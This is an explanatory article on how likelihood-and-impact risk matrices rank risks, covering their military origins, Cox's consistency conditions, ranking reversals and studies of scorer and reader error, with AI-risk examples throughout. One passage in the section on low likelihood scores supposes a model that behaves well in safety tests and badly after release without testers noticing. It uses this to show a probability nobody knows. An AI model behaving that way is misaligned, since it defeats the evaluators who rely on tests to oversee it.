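# How likelihood-and-impact rankings treat uncertain but pivotal AI developments

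## What is a likelihood-and-impact ranking?

A likelihood-and-impact ranking is a method for deciding which of many possible events deserve attention first. The people who make the list score each event on how likely it is and how much harm it would do, then sort the events by the two scores together. Safety engineers, hospitals, universities and government departments use this method, as do many of the people who decide which risks from artificial intelligence (AI) to deal with first.

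A two-axis ranking is any method that scores items on two scales and orders them by both scores or by their product. The best-known kind is the risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of impact along the other. Each cell has a priority, often shown as a colour from green to red.

### Filling in a risk matrix

Suppose a hospital is about to give its staff an AI assistant that drafts letters, answers patients' questions about appointments and summarises medical records. The scoring rules in this example come from Lancaster University's *Risk Scoring Matrix* (2024).

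The managers first set scales for likelihood, from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain), and impact, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They multiply the two ratings to get a score, which determines the response. A score of 17 or more calls for immediate action, 12 to 16 for action before the next review, and 5 to 11 for action if existing resources can cover it. Scores below 5 require no action.

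Next they list the events and place each one in a cell. They usually choose the impact band first and then ask how likely an impact of that size is. IEC 31010, the international standard on risk assessment techniques, describes this procedure, and Malaysia adopted the standard unchanged as Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021). Finally, they rank the events by score.

| Event | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
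|---|---|---|---|
| Staff paste patient records into an outside service | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| The assistant gives patients wrong appointment times | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| The assistant goes offline for an hour | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| The assistant leaves allergies out of many summaries and nobody notices | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The last two events tie. The managers gave the missing allergies a likelihood of 1 because nobody at the hospital had ever seen this happen, but the assistant was not yet in use. A likelihood of 3 would have raised the event's score to 15 and put it first on the list.

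Matrices vary in size and in how they define their bands. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows three to eight bands on each side. The bands can be words, such as "remote", or ranges of numbers, such as one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 a year. Each numerical band usually covers ten times as much as the one below it, so the product of likelihood and impact can differ by a factor of 100 between two risks in the same cell. The ministry therefore treats the matrix as a coarse tool.

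### Where the tool came from

The matrix grew out of American weapons programmes. In *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, McAllister and Turner trace it through the editions of Standard 882, the US military's rules for building safe systems. The first edition, in 1969, sorted hazards by severity and had no matrix. The 1977 revision added levels of probability, and matrices appeared in an appendix in 1984.

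A committee later chose the numerical cut-offs. McAllister and Turner trace the lowest, one in a million, to munitions work, where it "seemed unapproachable". To keep to five levels, the committee made the next band run from one in a million to one in a thousand. Slides from NDIA, an American defence industry association, reproduce the later grid from edition 882E, which rates both an improbable catastrophe and a frequent but negligible mishap "medium".

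The US Department of Defense's 1977 revision, *System Safety Program Requirements*, says that severity alone is usually enough to set priorities early in a design, because engineers generally cannot yet quantify a hazard's probability. Designers were to consider probability afterward, for the hazards they had failed to remove. Later users mostly forgot this advice.

Many civilian offices learned of the matrix through AS/NZS 4360, published in November 1995 as Standards Australia/Standards New Zealand's *Risk management* (1995). Peace, in *Risk management standard and deliver*, calls it the first published standard on risk management. Its 1999 edition had a five-by-five grid in an appendix, and Peace, a consultant in New Zealand, recalls that many users copied it without asking whether it suited them: "the matrix was the method!" The 2004 edition moved the grid to a handbook. In 2009 the international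 standard ISO 31000 replaced AS/NZS 4360 (Standards New Zealand, *New risk management Standard available now*, 2009). The current edition, ISO (2018), prescribes no matrix for assessing risk, but warns that highly uncertain events can be difficult to quantify, which can be a problem when the consequences are severe, and that combining techniques then generally gives more insight.

The grid is appealing because it takes little training to use, lets a manager compare a financial loss with an injury or an oil spill, and works where data are too thin for a fuller analysis. The Ministry of Defence also values it for keeping minor matters from overwhelming senior managers, but advises against relying on it alone for complex or high-consequence issues.

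It is less clear whether the grid leads to better decisions. Petroleum engineering researchers Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel looked for evidence and found more than 100 papers describing risk matrices in use, but no published study showing that the matrices improved decisions, according to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014).

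### Ranks, expected loss and the tail

The numbers on the hospital's grid are ranks. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes the different kinds of scale using terms from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. An ordinal scale gives only order, like school grades or finishing places in a race, so the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. Temperature in degrees has equal steps, so differences are meaningful. Weights, distances and probabilities also have a true zero, and it makes sense to multiply values or call one twice another only on scales that have one.

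Multiplying ranks can give equal risks different ratings. If each band represents a value ten times that of the band below, as IEC 31010 generally recommends, an event with likelihood 2 and impact 5 carries the same risk as one with likelihood 3 and impact 4, because the second is ten times likelier and a tenth as bad. But the products are 10 and 12, which Lancaster's rules rate "moderate" and "high". The International Maritime Organization avoids this in its index for ship safety by adding the ranks, because the sum then works as a logarithm of the risk. Adding doesn't solve every problem, since the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox has shown that a matrix can place a smaller risk above a larger one.

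The ranks stand in for expected loss, which is the sum of each outcome's probability times its loss (p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …). Suppose a company lets an AI agent work on its computer systems, and over a year there is a 90% chance of no damage, a 9% chance of $1 million in damage and a 1% chance that the agent destroys data worth $1 billion. The expected loss is $90,000 plus $10 million, or about $10.1 million, and 99% of it comes from the least likely outcome.

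That outcome lies in the tail of the distribution, where outcomes are rare and very large. A matrix handles the tail badly because the user has to pick a single impact for each event, a weakness that Standards Malaysia lists. A team that enters the $1 million accident leaves out nearly all of the expected loss, and if it enters the $1 billion one instead, the score may still not show how large the loss is, because the top band usually has no upper limit. In JPT's oil industry example, "catastrophic" begins at $20 million, so a loss of $50 billion, on the scale of BP's Macondo blowout, gets the same score as a loss of $20 million. Past records don't help much either, because they contain few or no extreme events.

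### What a low likelihood score can mean

The hospital's likelihood score of 1 for the missing allergies reflected a lack of knowledge. Another 1 on the same list could reflect years of good records, and the two would look identical. IEC 31010 defines likelihood as the chance of something happening, whether measured or judged by feel, so its definition covers both.

Sometimes a low probability is known with confidence. A company that has checked ten million AI transcriptions of doctors' dictation and found 100 wrong drug names knows the error rate is about one in 100,000. Another million checks would hardly change that estimate.

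Sometimes nobody knows the probability, such as the chance that a model will behave well in safety tests and badly after release without the testers noticing. There is no count of past cases, and any count would be incomplete because unnoticed cases leave no record. An honest tester could defend a likelihood score of either 1 or 3.

Sometimes experts have estimates, but they disagree widely. Researchers who have thought for years about whether advanced AI will lead to human extinction put the chance anywhere from well below 1% to well above 50%, and each of them may be quite confident. If half a panel rates the likelihood 1 and the other half rates it 5, the average is 3, or "possible", which is not what anyone on the panel thinks.

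A development is uncertain if its probability is poorly known or disputed. A wrong drug name in a transcription is therefore unlikely but not uncertain, while the model that fools its testers is uncertain and may also be unlikely. Standards Malaysia distinguishes lack of knowledge, which research can reduce, from chance variation, as with dice, which research cannot reduce. Two items with a likelihood score of 1 may need different treatment, such as leaving one alone and researching the other.

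An analyst can show uncertainty on the grid by drawing error bars instead of a single point, as the UK Ministry of Defence suggests. *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams*, a review in the journal *Safety Science*, describes scientific attention to the question as relatively limited. According to IEC 31010, its techniques apply best where there is some information and moderate complexity. For very novel issues, or where the parties hold strongly divergent views, conventional analysis "might not be useful or meaningful". Much of the debate about advanced AI involves such issues or disagreements.

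### Pivotal developments

A development is pivotal if it would change which actions are best, so even a large one may not be pivotal. A flood of AI-written spam, for example, might cost billions, but better filters would still be the best response. If AI systems instead took over most AI research, so that several years of progress happened in one, a ministry that had been drafting rules on a five-year timetable would want a different plan.

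With made-up numbers, the slow, careful plan might be worth 10 if research keeps its present pace and nothing if research speeds up, while a quick, rough plan might be worth 6 in the first case and 8 in the second. The speed-up is pivotal because it changes which plan is better. This is true however likely the speed-up is, but its probability still matters for what the ministry should do today.

A development can be both pivotal and uncertain. Officials may know well what they would do if AI research sped up but have no idea whether it will. Pivotal developments probably tend to be uncertain, since something that would overturn many plans has often never happened before and so has no track record. Such a development may also change the odds of other events on the ministry's list, but a matrix scores each event separately.

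Some committees use certainty-by-importance screening, which keeps only the items that look both important and well enough understood to act on. This helps them avoid wasting money on vague worries. But it openly counts ignorance against an item, whereas a risk matrix does so only if the scorer turns "don't know" into a low number. The model that fools its testers might pass on importance and fail on certainty, which is an awkward result if the committee is choosing research topics.

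### The charge against two-axis rankings

The criticism of likelihood-and-impact rankings is that they push uncertain but pivotal developments down the list or off it. A development would move down when scorers assign it a low likelihood because nobody knows how likely it is, or when averaging hides disagreement among the scorers. It would drop off when the organisation considers only items above a certain score or screens out uncertain ones.

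None of this has to happen. An organisation can weight its grid towards impact, and severe events often worry decision makers most even when they are very unlikely. A scorer with no idea of the probability might enter a high one out of caution. So the criticism needs testing on real exercises, preferably ones with published data on the spread of individual scores as well as the averages.

The claim that these rankings neglect uncertain but pivotal developments would gain support if ones that the scorers themselves considered pivotal ranked low because the scorers knew too little about them or disagreed. The items with the widest spread of answers would be the place to look. The ranking would also have to affect decisions about money, staff or rules, since a list that nobody acts on doesn't cause neglect.

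Finding uncertain but pivotal developments near the top of likelihood-and-impact rankings would count against the charge that these rankings place them too low. So would finding that they rank low because the scorers had good grounds for thinking them improbable. If an expected-loss calculation also ranked them low, the problem would not come from using two axes. A fair test requires deciding which developments count as pivotal before anyone knows how they turned out, because almost any long list will have ranked something low that later happened.

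## Why can a risk matrix put risks in the wrong order?

A risk matrix can put risks in the wrong order because its cells are rectangles, while risks with equal expected loss lie along curves. Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and expected loss is their product. A probability of 1 with a severity of 0.25 gives an expected loss of 0.25, and so do 0.5 with 0.5 and 0.25 with 1. The curve through these points cuts through cells, so some risks in a cell have an expected loss above 0.25 and others below it, but they all get the same colour.

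*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) lists four limitations: poor resolution, ranking errors, poor guidance for allocating resources, and ambiguous inputs and outputs. Cox urges caution in using matrices but does not call for abandoning them.

### Poor resolution

According to Cox, a typical risk matrix has poor resolution, meaning it can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

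A three-by-three grid shows why the share is so small. Suppose the top right cell is red, the five cells along the left and bottom edges are green, the other three are yellow, and risks are spread evenly over the grid. The colours guarantee the right order only when one risk is red and the other green, which happens for about 12% of pairs (2 × 1/9 × 5/9). A yellow risk is often larger than a green one, but the colours don't guarantee it.

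Risks of very different sizes can also get the same colour, which Cox calls range compression. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, built a matrix for infections that patients can catch from donated blood in Canada. The largest risk in the lowest-risk colour was 1,000 times as large as the smallest.

Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, replies that no tool can reliably compare more than a small share of random pairs of risks, and that it hardly matters whether a risk comes third or fourth in a top ten. Talbot writes on security risk and helped build software for assessing it. The first claim is too strong, because anyone who has a probability and a loss for each of two risks can multiply them and compare the results. It is more reasonable when the estimates are guesses, because the calculated order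 is then a guess too. A manager who looks at all ten risks loses nothing if the third and fourth are swapped, but leaving a large risk off the list is a serious mistake.

### The fuel leak

Krisper retells Cox's example of a ranking error in the matrix from edition 882C of the US military's safety rules. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably count as "frequent", the top likelihood band. The matrix rates the first leak medium because an ounce is a negligible loss, and the second high because 10 pounds is a marginal or critical loss, even though the first leak spills more fuel each week.

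But a leak of five ounces an hour loses 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds. The leak with the lower rating therefore loses more than five times as much fuel as the other.

The matrix puts the two risks in the wrong order partly because "frequent" has no upper limit, so 840 spills a week get the same likelihood rating as one. The severity scale also rates each spill separately. An engineer who had described the small leak as a weekly loss of 52.5 pounds would have rated it at least as high as the other.

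Talbot's main defence is that many bad ratings come from badly described risks. Talbot wants each entry to name the consequence, the asset, the source and the event. For example, "compromise of sensitive information" could become untrained staff posting the wrong files on the company website, losing the firm money and damaging its reputation. This would have helped with the fuel only if the engineer had noticed that the small spills add up, and people use a matrix to avoid that sort of calculation.

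### What a consistent grid has to look like

Cox proposed three conditions that a matrix should meet to avoid the worst errors. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a post for project managers on the blog Eight to Late, explains the conditions and sketches the proofs.

Weak consistency means that every risk in a red cell has a larger expected loss than every risk in a green cell. It places no condition on the colours in between. Betweenness means that a risk whose probability and severity rise together must pass through an intermediate colour between green and red, so a small change in the estimates cannot turn the lowest priority into the highest.

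Consistent colouring means giving equal risks the same colour. No grid can do this fully, so Cox requires it only for red and green. A cell is red if it contains risks at least as large as those in other red cells and none as small as those in any green cell. The rule for green is the reverse. A cell may have an intermediate colour only if it lies between red and green cells, or if it contains both risks larger than those in some red cells and risks smaller than those in some green cells.

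Weak consistency requires every red risk to have a higher expected loss than every green one, and this alone means that a red cell can't share an edge with a green cell. Suppose two neighbouring cells both cover probabilities from 0.5 to 0.75. The green cell covers severities from 0.25 to 0.5, and the red cell covers severities from 0.5 to 0.75. A risk with probability 0.74 and severity 0.49 is green and has an expected loss of 0.36, while a risk with probability 0.51 and severity 0.51 is red and has an expected loss of only 0.26. The same thing happens wherever a red and a green cell share an edge, because the curve of equal expected loss through the middle of the edge slopes downwards, so part of the green cell lies above it and part of the red cell lies below it.

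Weak consistency also means that no cell in the bottom row or left column can be red. These cells extend to a probability or severity of zero, so each contains risks close to zero, which are smaller than some risks in the green cell in the bottom left corner.

With all three conditions, Cox proved that every cell in the bottom row and left column must be green, and that no cell in the row or column next to them can be red. On a three-by-three or four-by-four grid with three colours, only one colouring is then possible. For four by four it is:

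| Probability | Severity 0–0.25 | Severity 0.25–0.5 | Severity 0.5–0.75 | Severity 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75–1 | green | yellow | red | red |
| 0.5–0.75 | green | yellow | red | red |
| 0.25–0.5 | green | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| 0–0.25 | green | green | green | green |

This grid is a good argument for using a matrix as a first sorting, because every red risk is larger than every green one. But it can still put yellow and green risks in the wrong order, sometimes by ranking a rare disaster too low. For example, the worst possible event (severity 1) with a probability of 0.2 has an expected loss of 0.2 and is green, while an event with a probability and severity of 0.3 has an expected loss of only 0.09 and is yellow.

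The proof also assumes that severity has a maximum, but the top band on a real scale usually has no upper limit. The bottom right cell, for the rarest and most severe events, then contains risks ranging from almost nothing to enormous. It cannot be red, because some of its risks are smaller than those in green cells, and it cannot be green, because others are larger than some of the risks in red cells. That leaves yellow, which doesn't show whether a risk in the cell is tiny or enormous. The hospital's missing allergies, with a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5, were in this cell. A potentially disastrous development would be there too if it got a likelihood of 1 because nobody knew how likely it was.

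### When the grid does worse than a coin

Cox's most damaging result concerns lists on which severe events are rare and mild ones are common. In a two-by-two grid that divides both scales at 0.5, a risk that is low on both scales is rated low, and one that is high on only one scale is rated medium. Suppose every risk on the list has probability p = 0.75 − c, where c is its severity.

| Severity | Probability | Expected loss | Rating |
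|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.065 | medium |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.110 | medium |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.135 | low |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.140 | low |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.090 | medium |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | medium |

The two risks rated low have the largest expected losses. More generally, every low-rated risk on the line has a larger expected loss than every medium-rated one. The expected loss at severity c is c × (0.75 − c), which equals 0.140625 − (c − 0.375)², so it peaks at a severity of 0.375 and falls equally on both sides. A risk is in the low-low cell when its severity is between 0.25 and 0.5. That is within 0.125 of the peak, so its expected loss is more than 0.125. When the severity is below 0.25 or above 0.5, the expected loss is less than 0.125, but the grid rates the risk medium.

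So whenever two risks have different ratings, the grid ranks them in the wrong order. If the severities are spread evenly from 0 to 0.75, this happens for four in nine pairs. A manager who follows the grid and tosses a coin for ties will then pick the larger risk about 28% of the time, compared with half the time if they tossed a coin for every pair.

The effect depends on how probability and severity are related. If they rise together (p = c), the same grid never misorders risks, because every high-high risk has an expected loss above 0.25 and every low-low risk has one below 0.25. Better colouring also helps, as in the four-by-four grid above, which correctly orders the risks on the line p = 0.75 − c by making them yellow if their severity is between 0.25 and 0.5 and green otherwise.

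More severe risks are often less probable. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that risk management contributes to this, because people work hardest to prevent the most serious events and so make them rarer. Selection probably adds to the pattern, since activities that often cause catastrophes tend to get shut down and hardly anyone lists events that are both rare and trivial. Most listed risks are therefore either common and mild or rare and severe. A list of AI risks might range from chatbots' everyday mistakes to the loss of control over an advanced system.

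Vatanpour and colleagues used their blood data on 12 infections to test whether Cox's problem occurs in practice. The infections ranged from Epstein–Barr virus, which 90% of donors carried but which they rated low in severity, to HIV, which one donor in a million carried. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81. Their matrix put the real infections in the right order and went wrong only when they added invented ones that fitted the pattern in the data. Two of these got a medium rating with expected losses of 0.21 and 0.5, while a common, mild virus got a low rating with an expected loss of 3. They concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope in their data, and they did not recommend abandoning matrices.

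### Budgets and unclear ratings

Cox also argues that nobody can allocate money well from the categories alone. Suppose a firm has $1 million to spend. It could cut the expected loss from a red risk by a tenth, from $10 million a year to $9 million, or entirely remove a yellow risk with an expected loss of $3 million a year. Removing the yellow risk saves three times as much, but the red one ranks higher on the matrix, which leaves out what a remedy costs and how well it works.

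Talbot agrees that the matrix should not allocate money, and says the risk manager should do that by weighing costs and benefits separately. In Talbot's example, staff may slip on water from a leaking kitchen pipe. The risk is low, but calling a plumber makes sense because it costs very little. This is sensible advice, but many organisations tie their response to the score, as the hospital's rules did.

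The ratings can also be unclear before anyone multiplies them. Cox notes that two people can give the same risk opposite ratings, because there is no objective way to choose one severity for an event with uncertain consequences. In the earlier example of an AI agent that might do $1 million or $1 billion of damage, a scorer could justify a severity rating based on either figure.

Words for probability cause similar trouble. *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel) cites an experiment in which participants took "very likely" to mean anything from 0.43 to 0.99, even though the guidelines defined it as a probability above 0.9. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) cites research showing that people treat probabilities below about 5% as if they were zero. A scorer who does this will put a 3% chance of catastrophe in the same band as a one-in-a-million chance.

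Talbot recommends defining the bands carefully and rating the "worst credible scenario", with several entries for a risk if necessary. Slipping on a wet floor might appear as a minor injury, a major injury and a death, each with its own likelihood. Several entries come closer to expected loss than one does. But somebody has to decide which scenarios are credible, and experts may disagree about that when an event has never happened. Talbot also expects independent teams with good definitions to reach similar rankings, but cites no trial of this.

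Wall, who worked at the US Naval Postgraduate School, adds that a matrix omits how much the decision maker wants to avoid each outcome. A loss of $20 million might bankrupt one company and barely affect another. Wall argues that if somebody else chose the matrix's colours, they do not represent the decision maker's risk at all.

A US Army grid that Wall reproduces weights likelihood at 0.4 and consequence at 0.6, without explanation. A catastrophic event that almost never happens scores 2.8, just ahead of a negligible one that is almost certain, at 2.6. Swapping the weights would change the scores to 2.2 and 3.4, putting the negligible event first.

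### Renumbering the scale and moving the bands

Thomas and colleagues, who also surveyed 30 oil and gas papers that use matrices, found further flaws in the scores. They scored a drilling industry example with three possible accidents in two ways. Most companies give the worst band the highest number, but some give it a 1, so that the lowest product is the most urgent.

| Accident | Probability | Loss | Score if 6 is worst | Rank | Score if 1 is worst | Rank |
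|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $1–5 million | 5 × 4 = 20 | 1 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 |
| Loss of control of the well | 10% | $5–20 million | 3 × 5 = 15 | 2 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 3 |
| Blowout | 5% | over $20 million | 2 × 6 = 12 | 3 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 1 |

The blowout moves from last place to first, although nothing about the well has changed. Thomas and colleagues assume typical losses of $3 million, $12.5 million and $50 million for the three accidents, which gives expected losses of $1.2 million, $1.25 million and $2.5 million. The usual numbering therefore puts the three in exactly the wrong order.

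The reversal happens because, when two pairs of numbers have the same sum, the pair that is closer together has the larger product. For example, 4 times 4 is 16, while 2 times 6 is only 12. Multiplying therefore favours events that are middling on both scales over rare and severe ones when high scores mean high priority, and does the opposite when low scores mean high priority.

The hospital's list changes just as much. If 1 becomes the worst score on both scales, staff pasting patient records into an outside service falls from first place to third, and missing allergies rise from last place to a tie for first.

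Adding the ranks removes this flaw, because reversing both scales then exactly reverses the order of the sums. Talbot also adds the ranks, but wrongly says that multiplying them would give the same functional results. An event with likelihood 1 and impact 5 has a sum of 6, so it ranks above one with likelihood 2 and impact 3, which has a sum of 5. The products are 5 and 6, so here too multiplication ranks the rare, severe event lower.

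The order also depends on where the bands begin and end. Thomas and colleagues kept the lowest probability band at 1% or less and set the upper limit of each later band at n times the previous limit, except for the highest band, which ends at 100%. They then varied n while keeping the loss bands fixed. A higher score meant a worse risk.

| Value of n | Severe loss of fluid | Loss of well control | Blowout |
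|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 24 | 25 | 24 |
| 2.20 | 24 | 20 | 24 |
| 2.25 | 24 | 20 | 18 |

At 2.15, the loss of well control ranks first. At 2.20, it ranks last and the other two accidents tie for first. At 2.25, the blowout ranks last. The order changes because 5% and 10% lie close to the edges of bands, so a slight shift in an edge moves an accident down a rank. Adding the ranks does not fix this, since the three accidents tie at 2.15 and the loss of fluid ranks first alone at 2.25. When Thomas and colleagues varied the loss bands instead, the order stayed the same under the usual numbering but changed under the reverse one.

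In a later article, Talbot replies that critics test badly designed matrices and vague risks, such as the drilling accidents. That may explain why two teams would rate the accidents differently, but it does not explain these reversals, because Thomas and colleagues used the same probabilities and losses throughout.

Scores also distort how much risks differ. With the losses that Thomas and colleagues assume, a blowout costs four times as much as a loss of well control, but its impact score is only 1.2 times as high. They measure the distortion with the "lie factor", which the statistician Edward Tufte devised for misleading charts. It is the percentage change in the real quantity divided by the percentage change in the number that represents it. From impact 3 to impact 4 on the drilling matrix, the midpoint of the band rises from $625,000 to $3 million, an increase of 380%, while the score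 rises by 33%, so the lie factor is 11.4.

This criticism applies to people who read the scores as amounts. Earthquake magnitudes are logarithmic, so nobody thinks a magnitude 6 earthquake is only 1.2 times as strong as a magnitude 5. A risk scale whose bands grow tenfold would also be regular, yet it would have a lie factor of 9 for the step from 1 to 2 and 36 for the step from 4 to 5. The drilling matrix has a worse problem, because the tops of its loss bands rise by irregular factors of 2.5, 4, 5 and 4, so no single rule turns the scores back into money.

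### What logarithmic scales repair

On a logarithmic scale, each step multiplies the quantity by the same factor, usually ten. When both axes use such a scale, the curves of equal risk become straight diagonal lines, so adding the ranks, as the ship safety index does, works better than multiplying them. Vatanpour and colleagues describe Levine's 2012 proposal to use logarithmic scales to reduce range compression. Levine still found matrices "often uninformative and occasionally misleading" where more severe risks tend to be less frequent.

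The blood data suggest that the order of risks depends heavily on how people combine the ranks. Vatanpour and colleagues already used tenfold bands for frequency, but their colours put two invented infections above a real virus that posed a larger risk. Adding the ranks puts the two invented infections below the virus and all 12 real infections in the right order, apart from ties. This is an easy test, though, because every severity on the list is an exact power of ten.

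Even with regular tenfold bands, a matrix can put some risks in the wrong order, because each cell covers a hundredfold range of expected loss and the ranges for neighbouring sums of the likelihood and impact scores overlap. An event with a probability of 0.9% and a loss of $9 million has an expected loss of $81,000. One with a probability of 1.1% and a loss of $1.1 million has an expected loss of about $12,000, but ranks one step higher because its probability falls just inside the next band. The order is certain only when the sums differ by two or more and the bands have limits at both ends.

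Better scales also seem to help readers. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people in all. Labels that rose geometrically improved comprehension, but a matrix did not always work better than plain text. The Winton Centre's Cambridge leaflet *Which risk should I fix?* presents a matrix whose cells grow with the risk, a shape the British government used in its 2020 National Risk Register. In a study, people who used the matrix got only 11 of 18 questions right.

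A logarithmic scale cannot make up for a missing probability estimate, and it increases the error that a wrong estimate causes. If one expert puts an event in the lowest of five tenfold probability bands and another puts it in the highest, their estimates of the expected loss differ by a factor of about 10,000.

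## What went wrong with risk matrices in engineering and finance?

Published risk matrices contain many of the errors expected from their arithmetic, and experiments show that people often misread them. It is harder to show that a matrix caused an accident or a financial loss. A badly coloured matrix in a conference paper may never have influenced a decision, and an accident that followed a bad rating may have had other causes. Official reviews of the Boeing 737 MAX describe one such rating in detail. The error in that rating came from engineers' assumptions about pilots.

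### Thirty matrices from the oil industry

To see how petroleum engineers use risk matrices, Thomas and colleagues searched OnePetro, a database of the industry's technical papers, and got 527 results. They dropped the 120 papers from before 2000 and kept 68 that recommended risk matrices as best practice and included an example. Some repeated the same example, so the final sample had 30.

The matrices in all 30 papers broke at least one of Cox's conditions for a consistent grid, but a single yellow cell in the bottom row is enough to do that. In eight papers the fault was more serious, and a red cell could contain a risk with a smaller expected loss than one in a yellow cell. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, a 45% chance of losing $25 million is red and a 5% chance of losing $250 million is yellow. The expected losses are $11.25 million and $12.5 million, so a company that addresses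 red risks first would leave the larger expected loss until later.

Losses of very different sizes can have the same impact score because the top band has no upper limit. Thomas and colleagues use BP's Macondo blowout to show how large a loss that band can include. They don't present it as evidence that a matrix contributed to the accident.

The papers also defined the bands differently. One defined an event as "frequent" if it happened more than once a year, and another if it happened more than once in ten years. An accident expected every five years would be "frequent" in the second paper and only "probable" in the first. Some definitions counted events at one site, others across a whole company or over the life of a unit. Engineers at different firms could therefore put the same risk at a well in different rows even if they agreed on all the facts.

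Other industries have the same difficulty. Vatanpour and colleagues quote guidance from Britain's National Health Service that a matrix should give consistent results when staff in different roles use it. They also quote the international standard, which lists significant variation between raters among the method's weaknesses.

*What's in a number?* (2018), a guest post on Wolters Kluwer's website, describes odd risk-scoring tables published by aviation regulators. In an example matrix from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, a nuisance that is likely to happen many times scores 10, one point more than an event that might cause serious injuries. A severity table from the International Civil Aviation Organization had no obvious place for an accident that kills one or two people, so a scorer had to rate it the same as the loss of an aircraft with everyone on board.

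These examples are good evidence that flawed matrices are common in print, but weaker evidence that they are common in practice. Thomas and colleagues deliberately chose papers that promoted matrices, and an author may simplify a matrix for publication. They also did not check whether the ratings had led a company to spend money on the wrong well. The survey alone does not support their conclusion that nobody should use matrices for decisions of any consequence. That conclusion depends on the mathematical flaws and on their view that people who recommend the tool bear the burden of proof. In a footnote, they concede that a matrix may be better than doing nothing, because any method that gets people talking about risks helps.

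Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that when Bratvold presented the work at a conference, some practitioners defended matrices as good communication tools. Bratvold replied that using them meant "having the wrong conversation".

### Do scorers avoid the ends of the scale?

A risk matrix is only as good as the scores people enter, and there is some evidence that scorers prefer the middle of the scale. Thomas and colleagues looked for a pattern in the six of the 30 oil papers that listed enough outcomes, more than 15 each. In those six papers, 83% of probability scores were in the middle of the scale, compared with 52% of impact scores. If scores fell evenly across a five-band scale, 60% would be in the middle three bands, so probability scores look bunched and impact scores do not. Thomas and colleagues also cite the risk consultant Douglas Hubbard, who found that 75% of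 the scores in a set of information technology projects were 3 or 4.

A larger study, *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases* (Smith et al., 2009), used records from working engineers. Smith et al. drew on psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's work on how people distort probabilities and values to form hypotheses about where points would fall on a matrix. They tested these with regression and other statistical methods. According to slides from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE, 2017), the data included 1,412 points from two programmes, covering both the original and current positions of risks. Smith et al. found that likelihood scores clustered in the middle, consequence scores were systematically too high, and points were biased along the grid's diagonal.

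The researchers did not know what each risk was about, though, so they had no independent estimate of how likely it was. Some of the clustering could reflect the risks' real likelihoods. Engineers rarely register an event that is almost certain, because they already treat it as a problem to fix, and they may not bother with one that seems nearly impossible. Bias would produce the pattern the study found, but that is weaker evidence than showing that particular scores were wrong.

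If scorers really do avoid the ends of the scale, the bias may push rare disasters up the list. Suppose a disaster deserves a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5, and a lesser event deserves a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 2. Their products are 5 and 10, so the lesser event ranks first. If the scorer enters likelihoods of 2 and 4 instead, the products become 10 and 8, and the disaster ranks first.

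### Checking a matrix against measured risks

None of this shows how often a working matrix gets real risks wrong. The blood-infection study by Vatanpour and colleagues came closer to measuring that, and its matrix ordered all 12 real infections correctly.

The frequencies came from Canadian public health reports for 1987 to 1996, but the researchers judged the severities themselves, on a scale from 10 to 100,000. They used the same severities to place each infection on the matrix and to calculate the benchmark risk. If they had misjudged how bad hepatitis C is, the error would have affected both the matrix and the benchmark, and the test would not have detected it. The study therefore tested only the matrix's arithmetic and colours, under favourable conditions.

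Such tests are scarce because people most often use a matrix when they lack the data to check its results. Vatanpour and colleagues considered testing matrices on drinking water, where their use is spreading, but chose another subject because monitoring data are hard to convert into rates of illness and outbreaks are rare in rich countries. They also found that public health specialists had taken little notice of Cox's warning since its publication. They advised using a matrix to inform a decision, but not basing the decision on the matrix alone.

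### What happens when people read a matrix

Experiments on readers avoid the problem of unknown risks because the experimenter sets the size of each risk. In their first experiment, Sutherland and colleagues showed 1,426 British adults two hypothetical flood risks. Each person saw them in an ordinary matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew with the risk, or a short paragraph of text. Participants then answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two flood schemes had reduced a likelihood more.

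| Presentation | Average score out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Matrix with growing cells | 7.75 |
| Ordinary matrix | 7.60 |
| Text | 7.21 |
| Matrix with square cells | 7.20 |

Only the matrix with growing cells beat the text by a statistically significant margin, about half a question. People got fewer than half of the comparisons right with every version.

The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, found a much larger effect from the numbers on the axes. Some people saw levels labelled 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The experimenters told both groups that each level was five times as large as the one before. The average score was 7.6 with the first labels and 10.4 with the second. The second labels made it easy to read off how many times likelier A was than B, which was one type of question in the test. The gain remained large when Sutherland and colleagues left those questions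 out.

The labels probably matter because 1 to 5 looks like a scale with equal steps. Lowering one flood from level 5 to level 4 looks like the same improvement as lowering another from level 2 to level 1. On the longer scale, the first is a reduction of 500 (from 625 to 125) and the second a reduction of 4 (from 5 to 1). A council that treats the two as equal could spend its money on a scheme that achieves very little.

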